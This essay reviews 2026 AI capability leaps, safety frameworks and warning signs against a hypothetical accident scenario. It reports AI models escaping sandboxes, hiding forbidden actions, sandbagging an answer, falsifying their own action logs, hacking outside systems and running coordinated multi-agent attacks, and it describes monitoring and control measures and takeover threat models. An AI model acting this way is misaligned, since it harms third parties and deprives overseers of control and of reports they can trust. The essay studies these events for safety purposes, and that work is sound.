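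As Anthropic itself points out, its safety policy did not require this decision. The company noticed the leap and acted on it before release, but it relied on its judgement about a danger that the policy's thresholds did not cover. It had also been using the model for some weeks by the time it published its measurements. This case had the first of the accident scenario's four links but not the second.

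### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

The hacking results cover only one field. To find out how much Mythos Preview had improved overall, Anthropic used the single scale on which it rates models and tests, its own version of an index that Epoch AI had developed. In the usual form of this method, called item response theory, a model of ability C has an expected score on a test of difficulty D of

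1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is much like the chess formula, with tests as the opponents. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they have taken different tests, in the same way that two chess players can have comparable ratings without ever having met.

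Anthropic plotted this index over time, using only models that beat the company's previous record. It then chose one model as a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the progress before it and another to the progress after it. The slope ratio is the second slope divided by the first, so a ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

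A single large step could account for most of that range. Suppose a company releases models at equal intervals and each improves the index by one point, until the latest improves it by 4.3 points. Measured from the model just before it, progress is 4.3 times as fast as usual. The average gain per model is 2.65 points measured from two models back, and 2.1 from three. The ratio shrinks as the breakpoint moves back, even though the leap is the same size. The figures are therefore compatible with a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the faster progress will continue.

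Mythos Preview's own score is also highly uncertain. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got widely varying results. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look better or worse.

Anthropic attributes the gains to advances made by human researchers, which it hasn't published. If it is right, the leap is more like the one in the Sable story, where people invent a better method, than like an intelligence explosion. But the people who made the advances presumably expected them to help, and the company was watching the model closely before the run ended. The size of the improvement and some of its consequences surprised the company.

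### Better behaviour and more risk

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released by nearly all its measures, but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger because people hire experts for harder climbs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more freedom than earlier models and watched it less closely, so its rare mistakes could do more harm.

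In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park. The model then went beyond its instructions by posting details of the escape on several obscure but public websites. It had not gained access to its own weights, so it could not have run independently of Anthropic.

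Early versions also occasionally took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden, then tried to conceal them. One came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its own answer should not be too accurate. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and found signs of concealment and of avoiding suspicion. The episodes occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, but a company that runs ten million interactions could still see up to a hundred.

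All the severe incidents involved early versions that had not yet received some of Anthropic's most effective alignment training. But Anthropic had already let staff use some of these versions, including the one that posted its methods online, so the 24-hour review did not guarantee against this kind of behaviour, though it may have ruled out something worse. Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The third link was only weakly present, since the model sometimes did harmful things to complete a task, but Anthropic found no sign that it had a lasting aim of its own.

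### GPT-6 Astra and the hardest test network

By the end of the year, hardened networks no longer clearly limited what AI models could break into. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Both Astra models did original security research along the way, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network, Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

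The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. That mistake would tend to make a model look stronger than it is, rather than hide a leap in ability.

Results from the security company Irregular suggest a smaller improvement than the enormous one implied by the jump from never to always. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack from beginning to end. The last column converts each improvement into chess rating points.

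| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 408 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 154 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 198 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 236 |

These gains are large, but all of them are much smaller than the 763 points that take a chess player from a 10% expected score to 90%. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite". The AISI result may therefore be a real example of the threshold effect that defenders of the Sable story describe, made sharper by an all-or-nothing score. It would have been hard to predict from average scores alone which model would achieve that result first.

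OpenAI doesn't seem to have been surprised. In August it warned that its coming Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and it later rated both at that level. It also required an alignment evaluation before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which could block access if the results were bad. The developer expected and tested for this large improvement, so neither of the first two links was clearly present.

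Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports on an AISI experiment in which GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated software projects that weren't part of its assignment. For example, it invented false identities and made honest contributions to win developers' trust before offering them malicious code. It attacked these projects in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly prohibited internet access. The thirtyfold reduction is encouraging, but the developer has to think of the rule in advance. If a model unexpectedly became much more capable, its developer would know less about which rules it needs.

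### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 incident closest to the accident scenario began during a routine series of hacking tests that OpenAI started in early July. Tens of thousands of AI agents were each supposed to work on a problem while cut off from the internet and from one another. Many ran on a research model that was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI never planned to release. Some agents found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

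The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lets readers compare what the agents were doing with what the company knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a first message for others during a training run | Nothing, apparently |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw messages and internet access |
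| 4–5 July | Their activity made an internal service fail | Security staff responded but didn't understand what the messages meant |
| 8 July | They set up a new message board after the repairs | OpenAI had resumed its tests |
| 10–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI hadn't noticed |
| 16 July | They had turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
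| 19 July | They gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and said so publicly |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the alert. Hugging Face had told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

A team inside OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant they were. For weeks, OpenAI had the evidence and did not act on it, which in the accident scenario would be as bad as having no evidence. Several independent ways of detecting a problem make a company much safer only if whoever detects it can get the work stopped.

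OpenAI also had monitoring that would probably have worked, but it didn't use it in these tests. It was already using AI to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding. OpenAI later ran its current monitor on the records and concluded that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A group of agents that nobody had tested

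OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was much larger than people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had given the impression that one or two agents had gone astray. The newspaper was reporting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

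The agents divided up the work, and one gave hundreds of assignments to others. They reached goals that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. OpenAI thinks this began with training in which agents were supposed to cooperate on a shared task. The models then did the same where they were supposed to work separately.

OpenAI's agents were surprisingly capable as a group, though no single agent had to be far more capable than OpenAI expected. A company that tests its agents one at a time will not measure what they can do together. In the Sable story, the AI also becomes much more powerful when 200,000 GPUs run as one mind. Nobody had designed OpenAI's agents to be a group, and they worked together far more crudely. They had to leave one another written messages, got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

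The agents were trying to get a passing score. The test set had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which turned out to be impossible. These unsolved problems made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems that came up on the message board, so an agent's problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there if it was unsolved. Within hours the agents had a way to work out the answers without solving the problems. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. The attack didn't improve their scores.

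Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and apparently weren't thinking about human readers, but people would have relied on the same transcripts. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and left.

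The investigators say they looked mostly at one week in July and did not study the earlier training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in a few places they point out.

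Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the AI cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months or so, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company. The agents might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work.

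"Halfway" is only an impression, and the remaining half may be much harder. The agents of July made little effort to hide from people, and their shared goal would have been pointless once the test was over. They also had no plan for when OpenAI turned them off. When staff understood what was happening, they stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights. OpenAI failed to notice for weeks, and the agents were clearly misaligned, but they were nowhere near a decisive advantage. The group was more capable than OpenAI expected, as in the first link, but the gap was far smaller than in the Sable story.

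### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic had similar incidents, with less coordination between agents. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four in which Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

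In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. These do not include Mythos 5's attempt to attack real people during an AISI test.

The models had some excuse, since their developer had told them that nothing was real. But if a model is 90% sure of this and attacks, there is still a 10% chance that the target is real. If it does this ten times, and the cases are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one target is real. Evaluation awareness is therefore also dangerous because a model that has learned to expect tests everywhere may do real harm while thinking it is in one.

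Anthropic was wrong about what environment its models were in and how they would behave. It had not missed a jump in their capabilities, since it already knew they could hack. The models had access to the outside world when Anthropic believed they had none, and a model far more capable than intended would have had the same access.

### Two readings of the year

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares looked back at these events with their colleague Duncan Sabien. In their account, Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" by March, and AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, though the public didn't learn how bad it had been until August. On this reading, 2026 was the year companies began to have the accidents the book had warned about, while the systems were still weak enough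 for people to survive them.

A more reassuring reading is that the leaps in capability were noticed and handled. Anthropic saw early that Mythos Preview was unusual, reviewed it before giving it to staff, and kept it from the public while defenders started work. OpenAI knew roughly what the Astra models could do before release. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were stopped within about a day of the alert, and outside investigators were at OpenAI ten days later.

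For capability leaps in single models, the reassuring reading fits the evidence better. Anthropic can fairly be said to have "stumbled upon" the hacking ability, since it did not train for it, but the company found it through deliberate testing and responded before release. The reassuring reading fits the summer's incidents badly. OpenAI overlooked what its agents were doing for nearly eight weeks, and both companies wrongly believed they had cut their models off from the outside world. Those failures did limited damage mainly because the models had narrow aims and limited abilities, and a large enough leap in ability would remove the second of these protections.

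### The Riemann hypothesis

In the Sable story, Sable becomes able to prove the Riemann hypothesis on the night of its leap but hides this from the engineers. About fourteen months after the book's publication, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in a form that a computer could check. Mowshowitz notes that the community behind the Lean proof checker has verified the proof (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

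Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had still put it in 2035, about nine years later than it came. AI Impacts counted an advance as a discontinuity only if it came at least ten years ahead of past trends, rather than forecasts, but this was still a very large error about a problem that many people had been following. Rob Bensinger's guess that the Riemann hypothesis might be the next test to fall suddenly, as ARC-AGI had, turned out to be a good one.

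Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. He said that, before the proof, people had named the Riemann hypothesis more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This counters the suspicion that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything whose results can be tested, including making better AI. He compared the achievement to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't yet suitable for weapons, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

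Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that the proof means powerful AI is close but thinks it should not make people more pessimistic about the outcome. AI became superhuman at research before it could act very independently. He considers this order lucky for safety, since the companies had been working on both. He also points out that a large advance in capability came without the loss of alignment that Soares calls a sharp left turn.

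The second point is reasonable evidence against the more extreme versions of Soares's argument. It isn't decisive, because Soares expects the turn when an AI masters many fields, and one proof doesn't show that Claude had done so. The first point is harder to accept after the summer, when seven hundred agents spent days planning and carrying out an attack. That takes a good deal of independence, even if they used it badly.

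The clearest difference from the story is that Claude helped publish the proof. A model that wanted to hide its progress would have had a strong reason to withhold the one result that so many people had named as a warning sign, so the publication is some evidence that Claude wasn't concealing its mathematical ability. Before 20 November, though, people could infer little from the lack of a proof, because forecasters expected none and Galvanic's engineers also found none in the morning.

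## Warning signs and what developers do when they appear

Galvanic's engineers could learn almost nothing from the missing proof, but developers have better signs to look for. Some suggest that a model's capability is increasing sharply, some that the company's tests can no longer measure that capability, and some that the model's aims are going wrong. Each sign would be absent in at least one of the ways the accident could happen, and most also appear when nothing unusual is happening.

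### Signs of a leap

The earliest direct evidence would be a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, that does better than the developer expected. To recognise one, staff have to forecast the results before the run begins, then test checkpoints as the model trains. Early signs of unusual ability led Anthropic to hold its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. The developer could have anything from days to a couple of months of notice, depending on how much of the run is left.

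Real leaps are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false. Suppose one run in fifty produces a leap, and a check catches 90% of leaps but also goes off in 10% of ordinary runs. Over a thousand runs, it would catch 18 leaps and go off in 98 ordinary runs, so only about one alarm in six would be real. A check on early results would also have missed Sable, whose leap came in one night after its main training. It would help little with the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects, because a new kind of system has no earlier trend to compare it with.

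A new training method can give more notice, because researchers usually try it on small models first. They can measure the gain by asking how much more computation the old method would need to do equally well. Under Kaplan's scaling law, a method that lowers the loss by a fraction x is worth

(1 − x)^−20

times the computation. A 5% reduction is therefore worth 2.8 times as much computation, and a 10% reduction about 8 times. The worrying case is a large gain that nobody can explain. The company then has until the full-sized run to investigate, which is probably weeks or months. Many such gains are false alarms, either because the method stops helping at larger scale or because test answers have leaked into the training data. Small experiments can also miss a real leap. Sable's parallel method needs a huge number of GPUs to show its full effect, so on a few GPUs it might have looked ordinary.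 If AI researchers found a hundred improvements of 5% each, every one might be easy to explain, but together they would make the process about 130 times as efficient.

AI's growing share of research work is a sign of that last route. Companies can measure how much work AI completes with only high-level supervision, as Anthropic does. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (September 2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had played a significant role in supervising. This sign may appear a model generation before the leap, since a model's research mostly benefits its successors. But AI's share of the work can overstate how much it speeds up progress. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code while speeding up the company's overall progress much less. The sign would not appear if people discovered the new method themselves,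 as they do at Galvanic and in Byrnes's small laboratory.

### Signs that the tests have stopped working

A company can count how many of its tests still separate the newest model from the one before. This gives little warning, because a single new model can reach the top score on a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Staff were concerned that its training data might have contained material from the test, so they built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, all disclosed between June and August. The perfect score had reflected a real improvement, since Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the replacement, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

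Models often reach the top scores on a test, so when this happens, a company mostly learns that it needs a harder one. If a model improves sharply in a skill that nobody tests, the existing tests will still separate models normally. The tests would even appear to be working well if a model deliberately scored in the middle of the range.

### Signs of harmful aims and growing reach

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a set of indicators that people might be losing control of AI, based on a method intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) matched some of these indicators to behaviour that Anthropic had reported.

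| What Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Unspoken suspicion of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests | Scheming or deception |
| Early versions covering up what they had done and deleting traces | Deception or self-preservation |
| Searching for passwords and getting at resources it was not supposed to use | Unauthorised acquisition of resources |
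| Shutting down more jobs than the user asked for | Goal misgeneralisation (good performance in training that turns into pursuit of the wrong goal elsewhere) |

Developers can measure misbehaviour by monitoring ordinary use or by setting traps. The rate of misbehaviour is a better measure than the number of incidents, because incidents still double if people use AI four times as much and it misbehaves half as often per use. Tests can also exaggerate the problem. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way twice as often as earlier models, usually covertly, but it did not start any sabotage itself.

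Misbehaviour has not risen steadily with capability in OpenAI's models, so developers can't count on weak models to give years of warning. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test that gave models a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard hacking task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests in which it was told to develop exploits. The more capable Astra never tried. OpenAI then found that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than Astra. Extrapolating from each model to the next would have been wrong both times. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a model might behave excellently right up to the moment its capabilities leap.

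A model that takes resources without permission might also be gaining the power to resist people. Logs can show unexplained use of chips, passwords or money. Most of the time, an agent that looks for a password is probably just trying to finish its job. When the sign is real, it comes late, because the model has already begun to act. The sign might never appear if customers gave the model the access it needed.

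Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that the most worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview appeared only during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. They want developers to rely less on tests before release and more on introducing models in stages, monitoring them live, and repeatedly deciding whether to continue.

### How safety frameworks turn signs into rules

The leading companies have written policies that set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they will add safeguards or stop. Early versions also specified when to test, usually in terms of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). By Forethought's estimates, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year (4.5 × 3). The last column shows how often each rule would require a test at that pace.

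| Policy | Growth in effective compute that triggers a test | Time limit | Time to reach the compute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times | None | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 6 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of improvements after training | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of improvements after training | 8 months |

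These rules would work well if capability rose smoothly with computation. Sable's training computation grew by about 3% overnight, so none of the compute triggers would have required a new test. OpenAI's 2023 policy also called for a new test after any major algorithmic breakthrough. That rule would have covered Sable if somebody at Galvanic had realised that the new method was a breakthrough.

Because a model can improve between tests, and tests can understate its ability, developers need a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. The same idea works with the length of tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at tasks that take a person 160 hours, the developer tests every three months, and weak elicitation may make the tasks seem a fifth of their true length. At METR's rate of progress, the developer should act when its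 tests show

160/(5 × 1.41) ≈ 23 hours

If the tests were accurate, this margin would trigger the warning about seventeen months too early, putting a company at a disadvantage in a race with its competitors. Even this margin would not cover a tenfold leap between two tests.

Anthropic has moved away from precise triggers. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". Version 3.0, from February 2026, keeps capability thresholds but puts more weight on judging the overall risk. One threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Another is AI that people rely on heavily and that has enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic must also publish regular Risk Reports, and if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report,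 it must explain how this changes the assessment. *Time* magazine reported that in the new version Anthropic also dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if safeguards were not ready.

A company that judges overall risk can consider evidence that no test captures, but it can also more easily talk itself into continuing. An obligation that begins with release comes too late to prevent an accident during internal use, although Anthropic says its assessments also inform decisions about whether to continue training.

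OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The 2023 version had four levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review of the revision, argues that the two lower levels restricted almost nothing but helped people think about how far models had come.

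OpenAI's 2025 thresholds apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI put autonomous replication, sandbagging and getting round safeguards, all of which Sable uses, in a separate group for further research because it did not yet understand them well enough. The revised framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported.

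Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". Later versions replaced the sixfold trigger with regular tests and an alert threshold, set low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. They also include tests for any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. This rule is the closest to the accident scenario. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

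### OpenAI's alarm over Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High.

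The phrase "cannot rule out" meant that doubt was enough for OpenAI to act. Without waiting for proof, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and monitored all its work as an agent.

OpenAI first paused training that summer because of the Hugging Face attack in July. It stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it made its research systems more secure. The August alarm then led it to pause any work with Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. That run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released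 Astra two days later, 27 days after the announcement.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that OpenAI may have been the first leading laboratory to slow development because of what its own AI could do. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that decision was about release rather than development.

The pause also led to lasting changes. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that need more computing power. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity becoming apparent. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Galvanic, by comparison, let Sable run for sixteen hours. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches.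 Detectors that read internal activity might also catch suspicious activity in a model that does not reason in words, though nobody knows how well they would work on a model as unfamiliar as Sable.

On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The change reportedly happened at the end of July, so it was not a response to the Astra result. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still exists and that leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject. Specialists may be better at judging each danger, but a general leap in capability could be moderately surprising in every field without being alarming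 in any of them. Somebody therefore has to combine the specialists' results, presumably Jain.

### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks by itself. But Jain said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

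In this case, a company found misbehaviour in a more capable model and gave up a product because of it. The usual tests caught the misbehaviour, perhaps because the model did little to hide it. But withholding a model from release doesn't remove the risk of using it internally. In November, Axios reported that staff at two AI companies feared that their internal models were unsafe to release.

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that AI is currently too complex for such rigour. But requiring documentation during training could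 still stop an accident that a rule covering only release would miss.

### A cap on progress measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

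Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and equals e^L, where L is the loss in nats. A perplexity of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The Hoffmann formula gives a perplexity of 7.0 for the model with 70 billion weights, 6.1 with a hundred times the computation, and a minimum of 5.4 for any model on the same text.

Developers can forecast perplexity, as they do loss, so a company could know before a training run that its next model would cross a limit. They can also compare a model's perplexity directly with a person's, because people can play the same guessing game. But in 2022 researchers at Redwood Research found that even fairly small language models beat people at this game, so a better score than a human's is little evidence that a model would be better at other work.

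Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could, for example, adjust a finished model so that it predicted ordinary text worse but kept its other abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting the average web page.

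That last objection is the most serious for the accident scenario. More reinforcement learning could produce leaps like o3's while weakening the good habits that models pick up from human writing. The kind of brain-like AI Byrnes expects might be terrible at predicting web pages and still be superhuman at science. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow the most predictable kind of progress but do much less about the kinds most likely to surprise a developer. It might still be useful as one limit among several, since a company would find it hard to cross by accident.

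### Whether anyone would treat a sign as an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky discusses an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They put students in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three groups out of eight, compared with about 98% of groups if each student had acted as they would alone. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it 10% of the time.

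Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know at once that they can leave without looking foolish. Smoke is also evidence of fire, but it doesn't do this. He thought advanced AI would come with no such signal. He expected people to keep finding reasons why each new achievement didn't count as advanced AI, and experts to keep disagreeing until very late.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits his argument well, since Yudkowsky and Snider disagreed about what it meant even though it was the sign people had named most often. The Hugging Face attack fits too, because OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks and did not treat them as an emergency.

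The Astra result is the best evidence against him. OpenAI had decided years earlier what would count as Critical, so staff did not have to persuade everyone from scratch that the results were alarming. A company can prevent an accident with an internal alarm, even if the rest of the world never agrees. But this alarm worked for a danger OpenAI had already defined, and it is harder to define a threshold for an ability nobody has thought of. Fear of looking foolish in public also seems to have faded since 2017, judging by the hundreds of AI company staff who signed the statement asking for help with controlling the pace.

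MIRI criticizes what AI companies do after they notice warning signs. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a careful enough company would back off after the first few warnings instead of trying "cleverer and cleverer ideas until the warning signs finally stopped showing up". They also want such a company to call publicly for all AI companies, including itself, to shut down.

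No leading company has met that standard. Anthropic wrote in April that it was "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms, and it has kept building more capable models. OpenAI restarted its largest run after a few weeks and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after shelving that model's predecessor. But companies did not always carry on past warnings in 2026. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays", gave up a finished model, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

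Whether pausing, fixing and trying again is safe depends on why the warning stops. Suppose every new version has the same hidden fault, and the tests catch it 80% of the time. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If one passes, the company would release a faulty model believing it had solved the problem. Fixes that do remove the fault can produce the same sequence of failures followed by a pass. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs some tests that it never uses to guide the fixes and that the model does not recognise.

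## How likely analysts think the scenario is

Published probabilities for this exact scenario are hard to find. When AI researchers give figures, they usually mean an AI takeover or human extinction, whatever the cause. These figures set only an upper limit on the probability of this scenario. Someone who gives a 10% chance to all AI catastrophes combined can't consistently give more than 10% to one kind over the same period, but this kind of accident might account for nearly all of that 10% or almost none of it.

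### What the published figures cover

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who writes as evhub, warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The estimate doesn't specify how extinction would happen, so it includes extinction caused by a superintelligence that a company built on purpose as well as by one built by accident. It excludes a takeover that left people alive. Sable's pandemic, which kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the survivors dependent on AI, would not count either.

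Some estimates may also include deliberate misuse. According to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), doomsday scenarios generally involve either a self-improving superintelligence that controls people or bad actors, such as a rogue state, that use AI to do harm. The accident scenario is only part of the first category.

Speaking as a private citizen shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put it significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's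 view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, without limiting this to one year.

If nobody slows down, Christiano puts the chance of takeover at more than 10% and the chance of superintelligence at about 33%. If only a superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that, once it exists, it has a more than 30% chance of doing so within the year.

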